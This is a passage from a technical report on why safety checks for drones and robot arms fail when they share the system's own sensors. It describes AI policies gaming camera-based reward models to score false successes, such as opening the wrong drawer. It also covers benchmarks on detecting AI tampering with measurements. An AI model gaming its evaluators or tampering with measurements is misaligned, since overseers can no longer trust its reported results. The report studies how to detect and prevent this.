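where $C_s$ is the corruption function for that state. In most states it may change nothing. For a drone whose receiver puts it 30 metres further inside the fence than it is, the true reward over the playground might be 0 and the observed reward 1.

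They measure performance by regret, the true reward an agent loses compared with an ideal agent that knows the true rewards. Their impossibility result is that if any true reward can occur with any corruption, every learning method has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst possible method.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image, in which the true reward is $1 - R(s)$ and the corruption function turns $x$ into $C_s(1-x)$. The agent observes

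$$C_s(1 - (1 - R(s))) = C_s(R(s))$$

which is exactly what it observed in the original world. It therefore behaves identically in both, and its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step. The better it does in one, the worse it does in the other. This extends the argument about two flights with one record to a whole course of training.

Everitt and colleagues also examined milder conditions than arbitrary corruption, in which few states are corrupt, many are good and the agent can move freely between them. In some worlds that meet these conditions, with 100 states that might be corrupt, the agent's long-run regret can still reach 0.99 per step out of a maximum of 1. An agent designed to account for the corruption and maximise the true reward can do equally badly, because it cannot identify the corrupt states.

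This happens because an ordinary learning agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so nothing ever contradicts an inflated value. Feedback received in other states can contradict it. If at most $q$ states corrupt the feedback received in them, the agent can learn every true reward as long as it receives feedback about each state either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ different states. In the second case, a majority vote gives the right answer. With one corrupt state, three sources are enough, the same number that Antonante and colleagues' self-testing theory requires for one faulty module.

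For the delivery drone, a safe state might be the depot, where staff could check footage from a camera on the playground fence and enter the score after the drone returns. Reviewing the drone's own log there would not help, however many people did it. The theorem assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives the feedback, but the log would still contain the error made at the playground.

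When there is no outside feedback, Everitt and colleagues suggest optimising less aggressively. Their agent picks at random among all states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, a method called quantilisation. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and high rewards are common, its regret is at most about 0.06 per step. A company could choose among versions of its system in the same way. If 20 versions meet its safety target and only one has B's flaw, a random choice picks the flawed version 5% of the time, while choosing the version with the lowest reported rate picks the flawed one whenever it scores best. Random choice doesn't help if all 20 versions use the same poor detector.

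*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) gives a theory of the policies that emerge when an evaluator sees only part of what happens. It compares a policy that is optimal only for the evaluator's score with one that is optimal only for the true objective. Relative to the second policy, the first must show at least one of two faults. In "deceptive inflation", the evaluator overestimates the first policy by more, and its score rises, as with the shaded route. In "overjustification", the first policy gives up true performance so that the evaluator underestimates it less. For example, a drone might take a long detour over open ground because the oracle fails flights with weak satellite reception. Despite the word "deceptive", the definition refers only to average errors and scores, so it applies even to an agent with no intentions.

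### Robots trained on camera-based rewards

The best experimental evidence comes from robot arms, which are already trained with rewards computed from their own sensors. In *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) raised an arm's average success rate on four fast tasks from 42% to 97%. Every success detector that supplied the reward ran on the robot's own observations. In the picking task, for instance, a lift counted as a success once the gripper was high enough and had stayed closed for five steps. In a ball-balancing task, the robot's height reading drifted steadily during each attempt, so the researchers withheld it from the network that predicts future reward, in case the network used the drift to tell how much time had passed. A drone developer might copy this precaution.

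Training on a camera-based reward can also fail completely. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated arm to fit a nut onto a peg, using a general vision-language model to judge success from video. The reward rose over five training runs, but the arm never completed the task. The model often labeled the task a success as soon as the arm picked up the nut.

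Models built for robotics make similar mistakes. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that was supposed to place a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel. The same model gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer correctly.

Gumbsch and colleagues improved the results by having a second model rewrite the judge's instructions, using 3 to 10 demonstrations and giving priority to avoiding false successes. This works when the judge misreads evidence that is in the video, but no instruction can help it detect a person who isn't visible in the image.

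Anyone watching the robot could easily notice a failure as complete as the one on the nut task. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports one that is much easier to miss. The researchers trained a robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using scores from Robometer, a model that rates robot videos. For comparison, they trained the same starting policy on the simulator's exact record of whether the middle drawer had opened. They then ran the resulting policies on a real robot.

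| Training reward | Right drawer, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Right drawer, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's exact record | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Training on Robometer made the robot better at the task but also much more likely to open the wrong drawer. A developer who tracked only task success would have seen steady improvement. The real-robot figures come from 120 trials per row, so the 14-point gap between the two rewards could plausibly be between 4 and 25 points. A second reward model produced the same pattern in simulation.

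### Why success and hidden failure rise together

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula. Developers often train a policy to raise its reward while a penalty keeps it close to where it started. If $\pi_0(\tau)$ is the starting probability of a particular run $\tau$ and $r(\tau)$ is its reward, the best policy under that penalty has

$$\pi_k(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{k\,r(\tau)}$$

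where $k$ is larger when the penalty is weaker. For small $k$, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is above the average for all runs. Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64 and wrong-drawer runs 0.61, against 0.32 for all runs together, because most failures achieved very little. Both outcomes therefore grew at the expense of those failures.

The same formula applies to a drone. Suppose an untrained delivery agent delivers safely on 20% of attempts, delivers by crossing the playground in the oracle's blind spot on 10%, and fails to deliver on the other 70%. A safe delivery gets a reward of 1, the shortcut gets 1.1 because it is quicker, and a failed delivery gets 0.

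| $k$ | Safe delivery | Hidden breach | No delivery | Passed by the oracle as a safe delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% | 70% | 30% |
| 1 | 35% | 19% | 45% | 55% |
| 3 | 54% | 36% | 9% | 91% |
| 10 | 42% | 58% | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 21% | 79% | 0% | 100% |

Up to $k = 3$, safe deliveries and hidden breaches rise together. With stronger optimisation, the shortcut's small advantage dominates and safe deliveries decline, while the oracle's results keep improving. Luo and colleagues also saw this later stage in a restricted version of the drawer experiment, where one training method pushed the policy so far towards high scores that wrong-drawer runs displaced successful ones.

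Robometer's overall accuracy mostly hid how poorly it recognised wrong-drawer runs. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.85 at separating successes from all failures, but only 0.54 at separating successes from wrong-drawer runs. The overall score was high because at least three-quarters of the failures were ordinary ones that were easy to recognise. A drone oracle could likewise score well overall mainly by recognising crashes and lost parcels.

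Developers can also use the formula as a check before training. They run the starting policy, label every run with its true outcome, and compare the average reward for the dangerous outcome with the average for the runs it could replace. In a task where the arm had to stack a red cube next to a decoy, Luo and colleagues predicted before training which of three arrangements would go wrong. Training on Robometer raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two. They applied the check in nine studies, seven of them before training, and it was right in all nine. It needs 120 to 512 labelled runs, compared with 5,040 runs for one training session.

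A drone developer could do the same in a simulator by taking the labels from the simulator's record of where every person is, rather than from the drone's own log.

Luo and colleagues also found a fix. After each run, they returned every object that the instruction had not mentioned to its original place, rendered the images again and scored those with Robometer. On the starting policy's runs, the new score averaged 0.19 for runs that opened the wrong drawer, compared with 0.27 for all runs. Training on the new score raised the share of wrong-drawer runs only from 14% to 16%, about the same as training on the simulator's exact record. Unlike with a shared blind spot, the original images did show which drawer had opened, but Robometer scored them wrongly.

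Wan and colleagues propose another test, to be repeated throughout training. Developers give the runs that the training checker passed to a panel of checkers that the policy has never trained on, and report how many the panel rejects. This would expose a quirk of one model, but not a person the camera missed if every checker on the panel relies on that same camera.

They also warn that an error margin measured before training may not hold afterwards, because the policy now produces different runs. In the two-route example, the detector goes from missing 10% of nearby people to missing 60% when the drone moves into the shade, even though the detector is unchanged.

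### Detecting false successes and tampered measurements

Developers can also look for false successes after the runs are finished. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) collected 500 simulated runs of each of two tasks that the robot's own check had marked as successful. The simulator showed that 48% of the runs in one task and 32% in the other had failed, partly because Bedi had deliberately disturbed the objects. These errors matter for training because robots that learn by imitation treat runs marked as successful as good examples.

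Bedi then trained detectors to find the false successes. When the robot passed a cube from one arm to the other, detectors using joint movements found 97% of them, and detectors using the final camera image found 99%. When it inserted a peg, the figures were 65% and 94%. The joint-movement figures are upper limits, because they depend on speed differences of about one part in a thousand, which the noise of real sensors would hide.

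A harder version of the problem is measurement tampering, in which an AI system alters several measurements so that together they show a good result that never happened. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets for testing detection methods. In one, short programs may remove a diamond from a vault and also change the functions that report whether it is there. A detector learns from simple examples with reliable measurements and from harder ones whose measurements may be false, without being told which of those measurements are false. It must then tell real successes from fake ones when every measurement is positive.

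One method trains a detector on cases where the measurements disagree, which suggests that something has interfered with some of them. The detector learns what interference looks like, then searches for it where all the measurements agree. It worked best on a collection of stories about an AI with a profit target, but was still far less accurate than a detector trained on the true answers. On a collection about whether computer programs were correct, no method did much better than simple baselines. The researchers wrote the tampering into the examples, so the results do not show how well the methods would work against tampering that arose in training.

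These benchmarks do not seem to have a direct successor. In related work, the research group EleutherAI trained language models to answer accurately for one set of names and by an unreliable rule for another, then tried to tell from the models' internal activity which way they were answering. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, the best method averaged 0.87 when it judged each answer as it came and 0.94 when it could examine all the test answers together. It was close to perfect on most question sets and unreliable on a few.

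Methods that read an agent's internal activity can reveal an error the oracle misses only if the agent has some evidence of it. They might help if a drone's agent sees raw camera images and the oracle reads only the list of detected people. They cannot help if both receive the same wrong position and nothing else that would reveal the error.

### Whether delivery drones have learned this

No public report describes a deployed delivery drone that learned to exploit errors in its own sensors or estimates. Research on drones that learn and receive false position data has focused on attackers. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025), for example, measures the difference between a simulated drone's perceived and true clearance from obstacles during spoofing. Developers could track the same difference during training without an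 attacker to see whether it grows.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist, because such flights would leave normal logs. Still, the robot-arm results come from policies that learned their movements from a camera-based reward. Training has much less to exploit in a drone that follows planned routes under conventional control. Selection is the more immediate concern for such a drone, since a company can choose policy B just by comparing the logged violations of two software releases.

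## Separate sensors on board the drone

A company chooses policy B over policy A because its oracle uses the same detections as the drone. An oracle with its own sensors doesn't depend on the drone for what those sensors measure. Sensors mounted on the drone are available on every flight, but they still have the same view of the sky as the drone, operate in the same weather and sometimes use the same battery.

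### How NASA's Safeguard works

NASA's Langley Research Center developed Safeguard, a unit that keeps a small drone inside its permitted area even if the autopilot fails. Young, Dill and colleagues, in *Safeguard*, describe the unit as deliberately simple and independent of the autopilot. It has its own high-grade GPS receiver, inertial sensors and altimeter, and the designers require its position estimate to be more accurate than the drone's.

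Before the flight, the operator loads one polygon that the drone must stay inside, any number of polygons that it must stay out of, and some figures on how it moves. Safeguard then uses three boundaries. The hard boundary is the fence. The terminate boundary lies a distance $\varepsilon$ before the fence, where $\varepsilon$ is the farthest the drone could travel after losing motor power. The warning boundary lies a distance $\rho\varepsilon$ before the fence, where $\rho$ is a factor greater than 1 that the operator chooses.

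Because $\varepsilon$ depends on speed and height, Safeguard can act before a violation happens. A drone that loses power at 30 metres falls for about 2.5 seconds, ignoring air resistance. In that time it travels 5 metres horizontally at 2 m/s and 12 metres at 5 m/s, so the faster drone gets its warning earlier.

The warning signal usually goes to the autopilot, which can turn the drone round. The terminate signal goes to a separate mechanism that cuts motor power or opens a parachute, because the autopilot itself may have failed.

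The geofence that Stevens and Atkins simulated in *Multi-Mode Guidance for an Independent Multicopter Geofencing System* also has its own sensors, processor and software, but it corrects the drone through the autopilot's controller, which steers by the autopilot's position estimate. Suppose that estimate is 30 metres too far inside the fence. When the drone crosses the fence, the geofence detects the breach and orders it to a point 5 metres inside. The controller moves the estimated position to that point, which leaves the real drone 25 metres outside. So even when the geofence's independent sensors detect a breach, the error in the autopilot's estimate can keep the drone from returning inside the fence.

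Safeguard uses two methods to decide whether a position is inside a polygon. Ray casting draws a line outwards from the position and counts the sides it crosses; an odd number means the position is inside. The other counts how many times the polygon's outline winds around the position. The developers specified the main functions in a formal language and proved many of their parts correct, including the one that decides whether a ray crosses a side. Dill and colleagues note that a complete proof of ray casting would be much harder.

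The proofs also assume exact numbers, but a computer rounds them. To test the effect of rounding, the developers ran the specification and the code on 500 polygons with 200 points each. Where the two gave different results, the developers checked that the point lay very close to a side of the polygon. This is good evidence that Safeguard applies the geofence rule correctly to the position it receives.

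### Flight tests and two real crashes

In one series of tests, an eight-rotor drone repeatedly crossed the edge of a rectangular area on the NASA campus while Safeguard recorded its signals without intervening. Young and colleagues report no false alarms and no missed detections. They describe no outside measurement of the drone's position, so the result supports the accuracy of the boundary calculations more than the accuracy of the positions used in them.

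In another test, the drone flew along a street at 8 m/s and a height of 30 metres towards a no-fly zone over a junction. Safeguard's warning made it back away three times. The researchers then simulated an autopilot that ignored every command. The drone flew on to the terminate boundary, where Safeguard triggered a landing that kept it out of the zone.

Geuther, Glaab and colleagues (2020), in *Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report*, went further and let Safeguard cut the power. They were preparing a drone competition and connected Safeguard to a small explosive cutter on the motor cable. They made 48 flights, totaling four hours in the air, and two ended with a real power cut.

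| | Tarot X6 | DJI S1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Height at power cut | 39.2 m | 28.5 m |
| Horizontal speed | 4.2 m/s | 4.9 m/s |
| Wind | 8 knots | 6 knots |
| Horizontal distance during the fall | About 18 m | About 15 m |
| Excess over a simple fall calculation | 6.1 m | 3.1 m |

The team had planned to fly both drones towards the boundary, but the Tarot failed first. When its operator switched to automatic flight, it shot upwards, began an emergency descent without holding its position and drifted with the wind towards a different one. The safety pilot was trying to regain control when Safeguard cut the power, and the drone crashed inside the permitted area. This test is the more convincing of the two because nobody had planned the failure or chosen the boundary.

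Both drones travelled farther than the simple calculation predicts, partly because of wind and lift from the propellers as they slowed down. On the Tarot flight, Safeguard's settings underestimated the effect. Geuther and colleagues therefore recommended a fixed extra buffer of 10 metres for winds of up to 15 knots.

### What a second satellite receiver can detect

In the 2020 tests, Safeguard used two GPS sources and ended the flight if either failed or if they disagreed too much. That rule catches a large fault in one receiver, but not spoofing that shifts both readings equally. In the beta-factor model, $\beta$, the share of failures that affect both receivers, may be small for faults in the receivers' electronics but close to 100% for interference.

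The drone itself can also affect both receivers. Geuther and colleagues first mounted Safeguard's GPS antennas on a tray under the drone. Moving them to the top, with a clear view of the sky, made the position error several times smaller.

To guard against problems with GPS itself, Young and colleagues added Locata, a positioning system that uses small radio transmitters on the ground. A false GPS signal would then make the two systems disagree. But Locata works only where transmitters are installed and the drone has a clear line of sight to them. Installing them is practical at a test site or a depot, but much less so along every delivery route.

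Developers could save weight by running Safeguard's software on the drone's existing navigation equipment, if that equipment is good enough. The geofence would then again use the drone's own position estimate, and Dill and colleagues warn that running the software this way gives up independence and some of the assurance.

### The two crashes at Pendleton

Wrong height data caused two Amazon delivery drones to shut down their motors in mid-air on December 16, 2024, at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) republishes Bloomberg's account. After dropping its package at a dummy house and returning to its landing pad, an MK30 cut the power to all six propellers at 217 feet (66 metres), fell and was destroyed. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same at 183 feet (56 metres).

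Bloomberg, citing NTSB documents, reported that faulty lidar readings led the software to register a landing. The documents reportedly attributed the faulty readings to a software update that had made the sensors more prone to error in rain. FLYING reports that the drones had incorrect altitude indications during a test of new software, but that the NTSB's final report records no rain in the area that day. The cause of the bad readings is therefore in dispute, but both accounts say the height data were wrong.

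The earlier MK27 had a lidar and two metal prongs under its body, called "squat switches", which are pushed in when the drone touches the ground. One of Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that the MK27 confirmed a landing only if two of these three sensors agreed. Amazon left the switches out of the MK30. Bloomberg could not establish why, but one source suggested a change in how the drones deliver. The MK27 was designed to be able to land in gardens, whereas the MK30 drops packages from about 13 feet (4 metres).

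If the source described the vote correctly, two working switches would have outvoted the lidar at 66 metres, because nothing was pressing on them. A switch works on a different physical principle from a lidar, so rain or a lidar software error should not affect both. However, if mud or ice had jammed both switches in the pressed position, they could have outvoted a correct lidar.

Amazon called Bloomberg's reporting misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. It said it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, the MK30 was safer than its predecessor, and regulators had validated the design. Amazon is right that the switches' value in this one case doesn't make the MK27 safer overall, but the crashes show that, with the software under test, wrong height data could stop the motors far above the ground.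 Amazon later changed the altitude system and said it now uses multiple sensor inputs so that one bad lidar reading cannot cause an accident, but did not describe how the system works.

A safety oracle that used the same height data would have recorded a landing when the motors stopped. A barometer could have exposed the error, because air pressure is measurably lower at 66 metres than at ground level. An accelerometer could also have exposed it after the shutdown, because it reads close to zero in free fall and 9.8 m/s² on the ground. By then the drone would have hit the ground in less than four seconds, so checking the height data against a separate sensor is most useful before the motors stop.

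### Checking evidence instead of recognising obstacles

A simple sensor is enough to confirm a landing, but a monitor that checks whether the path ahead is clear has to interpret far more data. In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) argue that such a monitor for a self-driving car needs three properties that are hard to combine. It should be verifiable, meaning simple enough for engineers to prove its software correct, tolerant enough not to stop the car for harmless readings, and sensitive enough to react to real hazards in time.

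In falling snow, a car's lidar monitor that brakes after only a few nearby reflections will stop the car for snowflakes, while one that needs many reflections may miss a motorcycle. Software that separates snow from obstacles could solve both problems, but it makes the monitor harder to verify. Automatic emergency braking has a related limitation. It can be simple and rarely brake without cause, but it may brake too late to prevent a collision.

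The proposed solution gives the difficult work to the main controller. The controller filters out the snow and selects lidar points to show that the path is clear. It sends these points, with the action it wants to take, to the monitor as a "certificate". The sensor signs each point cryptographically, so the controller can leave points out but cannot invent them. The monitor then makes three checks:

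- every point is at least the car's stopping distance away
- the points reach all the edges of the lane ahead
- the gaps between neighbouring points are no larger than a set limit

A lidar point shows that the beam travelled freely from the sensor to the place where it was reflected. If the gaps are at most $\delta$ in each direction, any obstacle wider and taller than $\delta$ must block at least one beam. If the obstacle is closer than the stopping distance, that beam's reflection will be too, and the certificate fails. Jackson and colleagues proved the underlying geometric result and checked it by computer for rows of up to about 100 points.

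The researchers tested the method on a one-tenth-scale model car. They used confetti as snow, and the monitor accepted certificates that left out the confetti when the way ahead was clear. They then altered the controller so that it wrongly discarded thin plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches. The monitor rejected the resulting certificate because there were gaps among the remaining points. The monitor needed 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller, and the researchers proved the monitor correct by hand.

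A second version checked the lane markings that a car's software had detected. On recorded drives, it caught several wrong detections, but it also rejected a correct one because the paint had faded. Each check took about 0.18 seconds, which the researchers considered too slow for a production car.

For a drone, the main advantage of a certificate is that missing evidence counts against the flight. The ordinary separation rule passes a flight when the list of people is empty, whereas a certificate requires the controller to show that the space is empty, and a person it has ignored leaves a gap in that evidence. The method cannot distinguish a person from a bush, so it suits a flight through open air better than a delivery in a garden. It can also miss thin objects. If the rows of points are 20 centimetres apart, a cable like the one in Waco could pass between them.

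Certified Control does not protect against a faulty sensor. The signature shows that a reading came from the lidar, but the reading can still be wrong. If the Pendleton lidars had signed their height readings, the signatures would have been valid. Jackson and colleagues suggest a variation in which the monitor has its own sensor and the controller only specifies where to measure. That would keep the monitor's software simple and avoid sharing a sensor, but the drone would have to carry an additional one.

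### How many faults redundant sensors can identify

Once a drone has several sensors, its software can compare what they detect. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) organise such comparisons in a diagnostic graph. Some nodes represent possible faults, such as "the camera missed an obstacle", and others represent tests. Lines connect each test to the faults it could reveal. An algorithm then looks for the faults that best explain which tests passed and which failed.

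They applied this to Apollo, Baidu's open-source software for self-driving cars, in a simulator. Apollo has separate obstacle detectors for camera, lidar and radar, and a fourth module that combines their results. They compared the four outputs in all six possible pairs and checked each pair for three kinds of error (a missed or false obstacle, a wrong position and a wrong type), which makes 18 tests.

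How many simultaneous faults the system is guaranteed to identify depends on how reliable the tests are.

| Behaviour of each test | Faults it can always identify |
|---|---|
| Fails whenever any fault it covers is present | Up to 5 |
| As above, but may pass if all the faults it covers are present | Up to 3 |
| May pass or fail whenever any fault is present | 0 |

The second row is the realistic best case for two detectors that can miss the same person. When both miss someone, they agree that nobody is there, and the test passes. The limit of 3 also fits the amount of redundancy, because each output is compared with three others. A fourth kind of detector would add more comparisons, but a second program reading the same camera would add much less protection than a new kind of detector.

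One simulated drive shows the effect of losing redundancy. A deer crossed the road ahead of the car. The radar detected it but the camera did not, so a test failed and the monitor raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision. The car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. As the car came closer, the deer left the radar's field of view. The camera and the lidar both missed it, so their results agreed and the alarm stopped for a few metres until the radar detected the deer again. An oracle that checked only the moment of closest approach could have treated that agreement as evidence of a clear road.

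Identifying the faulty part is harder than noticing that something is wrong. In the main experiments, the best method for identifying faults was 77% accurate at judging whether any fault was present. A much simpler rule was 89% accurate by reporting a fault whenever any test failed. That rule may be enough for an oracle that scores recorded flights, because the oracle can withhold a pass without knowing which sensor was wrong.

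### Weight, power and false terminations

Young and colleagues estimated that a rugged version of Safeguard could measure about 1 by 2 by 3 inches, weigh 8 ounces (227 grams) and draw 300 milliamps. At 5 volts, that would be 1.5 watts, a small fraction of the hundreds of watts that a delivery drone needs to hover. The weight matters more, because the power-cutting unit that Geuther and colleagues built also had an 8-ounce limit, and together the two could take up a fifth of the 5 pounds (2.3 kilograms) that an MK30 can carry. Additional cameras, lidars or radars would add more weight.

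Ending a flight by cutting the power also needs a lot of space. A drone flying at 12 m/s and a height of 60 metres would travel about 42 metres as it fell, without allowing for wind. Safeguard applies its limit whichever way the drone is heading, so it would cut the power even if the drone were flying parallel to the fence, 15 metres inside it. In a corridor 40 metres wide, no route would be far enough from both sides. The operator would have to fly lower or slower, or choose another response, such as a parachute or a controlled landing.

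False terminations are the most serious drawback, because they bring down drones that were flying safely. Suppose each of two GPS sources fails on one flight in 10,000, independently of the other. A rule that ends the flight when either source fails would bring down the drone on about one flight in 5,000. At Amazon's rate of nearly 6,000 flights a day, that is more than one drone a day. Requiring both sources to fail would nearly eliminate these cases, but the drone would then keep flying after losing its only cross-check.

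The published tests are far too small to measure such rates. Even if 48 flights had no false terminations, the true rate could still be 6%. Before cutting a drone's power over a street, a company would need strong evidence that doing so was safer for the people below than leaving it on.

An oracle that only scores flights avoids most of these problems, because it needs no cutter, parachute or room for a fall. NASA also planned to use Safeguard this way. In the postponed competition, the official scores would have come from Safeguard's own GPS log, while data from the competitors' drones would have supplied only an unofficial live score. In the Tarot crash, however, Safeguard lost power on impact before it had saved the last part of its log, so a scoring unit would need to save its data immediately or carry its own small battery.

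## Tracking drones and people from outside at a test site

Equipment on the ground adds no weight to the drone and keeps recording after a crash. It can also provide an external reference, which is a measurement of the drone or of people that uses none of the drone's own inputs. Covering a 3-kilometre delivery route with this equipment would be expensive, but at a test site developers can place it around the whole flight area and know where every obstacle is.

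### The true state in a simulator

A simulator already has the drone's true position $p$, because it uses $p$ to calculate what each sensor would measure. It adds noise to the measurements and passes them to the autopilot, which computes its estimate $\hat{p}$ as it would on a real flight. A developer can add a 30-metre GNSS error, score every flight once with $p$ and once with $\hat{p}$, and count the breaches that appear only when scored with $p$.

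In the UAV Testing Competition, contestants place obstacles to endanger a simulated drone, and each test earns points based on how close the drone comes to an obstacle. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* gives the 2024 scale: 5 points for a clearance below 0.25 metres, 2 points for 0.25 to 1 metre and 1 point for 1 to 1.5 metres. The organisers simulate each test three times and average the points.

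Repeating a test matters because its result can vary between runs. Khatiri, Panichella and Tonella (2024), in *Simulation-based Testing of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles with Aerialist*, show a test that a drone passed in some of ten runs and failed in others. They add that a simulated drone's performance depends heavily on the computer's available processing power.

Averaging clearances across runs can hide a near miss. If the smallest distances in three runs are 0.2, 2.2 and 2.4 metres, the average is 1.6 metres, which is above the contest's danger limit of 1.5 metres even though the drone almost hit an obstacle in one run. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* uses this average to confirm that a test is critical. That is reasonable for comparing test generators, but a safety oracle should keep the result of the worst run.

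Even in a simulator, an oracle can mistakenly use the drone's own estimate. PX4 logs the simulator's true position and its own estimate under different names, and it is easy to pick the wrong one. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin et al., 2025) describes PX4's logged local position as the "actual" position, although the autopilot computes it from GPS and other sensors. Aerialist, the competition's test bench, analyses flights mostly from the log, and its published description does not specify which position it uses to measure clearance. The choice may matter little with ordinary simulated noise, but if a developer adds spoofing, an oracle that reads the estimate will pass flights that would fail if judged by the true position. According to its user manual (*AERIALIST*, PyPI), the bench can also test real drones, whose logs contain no true position.

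Good labels let developers measure what a monitor misses. Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues simulated about 5,000 flights to test whether erratic steering commands warn of danger, and labelled some of the flights by hand. A monitor that relied only on clear signs of erratic steering would have missed 11% of the unsafe states in one of their two datasets and 36% in the other.

A simulator's true state describes only the simulated world. The tool that won the 2025 contests, described in *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator*, builds its tests from two boxes 20 metres tall, so a drone could pass every test and still be unable to detect a cable. Unless someone has programmed satellite signals to bounce off buildings, the simulated receiver will never have the errors those reflections cause. The simulator also puts the fence exactly at its specified coordinates,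 so the placement error behind the Orlando crash can't occur in the simulation.

On a physical course, somebody has to measure the drone's distance from obstacles. The *DECISIVE Test Methods Handbook* (2022), written for small drones in tunnels and confined indoor spaces, uses the minimum distance to an obstacle and the time to collision, the distance divided by the drone's speed. A drone 3 metres from a wall has 3 seconds at 1 m/s but half a second at 6 m/s. The handbook averages the lowest value from each of five flights. Four flights at 3 seconds and one at 0.2 seconds average about 2.4 seconds, so here too an oracle needs the value from the worst flight as well as the average.

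### How motion capture works

Motion capture is the usual way to measure a drone's position indoors. Several cameras around the room track small reflective balls, called markers, on the drone.

The operator first calibrates the cameras by waving a wand with markers at known distances from one another. The software calculates each camera's position, direction and lens distortion from many views of the wand. The operator then lays an L-shaped frame on the floor to set the origin and axes of the coordinate system.

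During the flight, each camera lights the room with infrared lamps. The markers reflect the light straight back and appear as bright dots, and the software computes the centre of each dot to roughly a tenth of a pixel. One camera gives only a direction to the marker. With two or more cameras, the software can triangulate by finding the point $x$ that best fits all the dots:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \sum_j \lVert u_j - \pi_j(x) \rVert^2$$

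Here $u_j$ is the dot's position in camera $j$'s image, and $\pi_j(x)$ is where a marker at $x$ would appear in that image.

The last step converts marker positions into the drone's pose, meaning its position and attitude. The software stores where each marker sits on the drone's body, $m_i$, and looks for the rotation $R$ and the position $t$ that bring this pattern closest to the measured points $\hat{x}_i$:

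$$\min_{R,\,t} \sum_i \lVert \hat{x}_i - (R m_i + t) \rVert^2$$

This needs at least three markers that do not lie on one line.

A camera with 2,000 pixels across a 60-degree view covers 0.03 degrees per pixel, so an error of a tenth of a pixel corresponds to about half a millimetre at 10 metres. In measurements, a well-calibrated system typically locates a still marker to within a few tenths of a millimetre and a moving one to within about 2 millimetres, at 100 to 500 frames per second. Most systems cover a room or hall 10 to 20 metres across. Larger areas need more cameras, and sunlight interferes with the infrared light outdoors.

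Motion capture fails in several ways.

- **Occlusion.** If the drone's body or a wall hides a marker from all but one camera, the software can't triangulate it. With fewer than three visible markers it loses the pose, and some systems fill the gap by interpolation.
- **Swapped markers.** If four markers form a square, the pattern looks the same after a quarter turn, so the software can report an attitude that is wrong by 90 degrees with no increase in the fitting error. Two drones with identical patterns can exchange identities.
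- **Calibration drift.** A knock or a change of temperature can turn a camera slightly. A turn of 0.1 degrees moves its line of sight by 17 millimetres at 10 metres.

An uneven marker pattern prevents most swaps. The software can detect a turned camera because its measurements usually conflict with those from the other cameras. But if the operator puts the L-shaped frame in the wrong place, the cameras' measurements still match, because the error shifts every position equally.

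### When the drone flies on the motion-capture feed

Many laboratory drones have no onboard positioning system that works indoors. Instead, a motion-capture computer sends them their pose by radio, and the autopilot treats it much like a very accurate GNSS fix. An oracle that reads the same feed is not independent of the drone's state estimate, however accurate the cameras are.

Suppose the operator lays the L-shaped frame 30 centimetres from its surveyed mark, and the obstacle's coordinates come from a separate survey. The planned path passes 1.6 metres from the obstacle, and the minimum allowed distance is 1.5 metres. The drone follows the path exactly in motion-capture coordinates, which brings it within 1.3 metres of the real obstacle. The oracle uses the same motion-capture feed, so it computes a distance of 1.6 metres and passes the flight. If the drone had navigated with its own cameras,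 its position estimate would have differed from the motion-capture position by 30 centimetres, and someone comparing the two could have noticed the error.

*Checking EKF2 Consistency via Log Files*, from a laboratory guide to flying PX4 drones with motion capture, recommends a common check on the autopilot. The user plots the innovations (the differences between measured and predicted positions) and confirms that they are close to zero. Small innovations show that the filter follows the motion-capture feed, but the check does not reveal a shift in the whole coordinate system, because the innovations stay small then too.

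The simplest solution is to let the drone fly on its own sensors and use motion capture only for recording. If that is impossible, developers can put markers on the obstacle as well. The error then shifts the drone and the obstacle equally and cancels when the oracle subtracts one position from the other. Developers can also check the motion-capture feed against a second instrument, such as a total station.

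Some laboratories imitate poor satellite reception by adding noise, delay or drift to the motion-capture feed before sending it to the drone. An oracle that reads the unaltered feed is independent of those added errors and can measure how they affect the flight. It still shares with the drone every error in the motion capture itself.

### Total stations, cameras and lidar outdoors

A robotic total station is a surveying instrument with a motor that keeps a laser pointed at a small glass prism on the drone. It measures the distance $d$ to the prism, the compass bearing $\alpha$ and the angle above the horizon $\beta$. If the instrument stands at a surveyed point $s$, the prism's position in east, north and up coordinates is

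$$p = s + d\,(\cos\beta\,\sin\alpha,\; \cos\beta\,\cos\alpha,\; \sin\beta)$$

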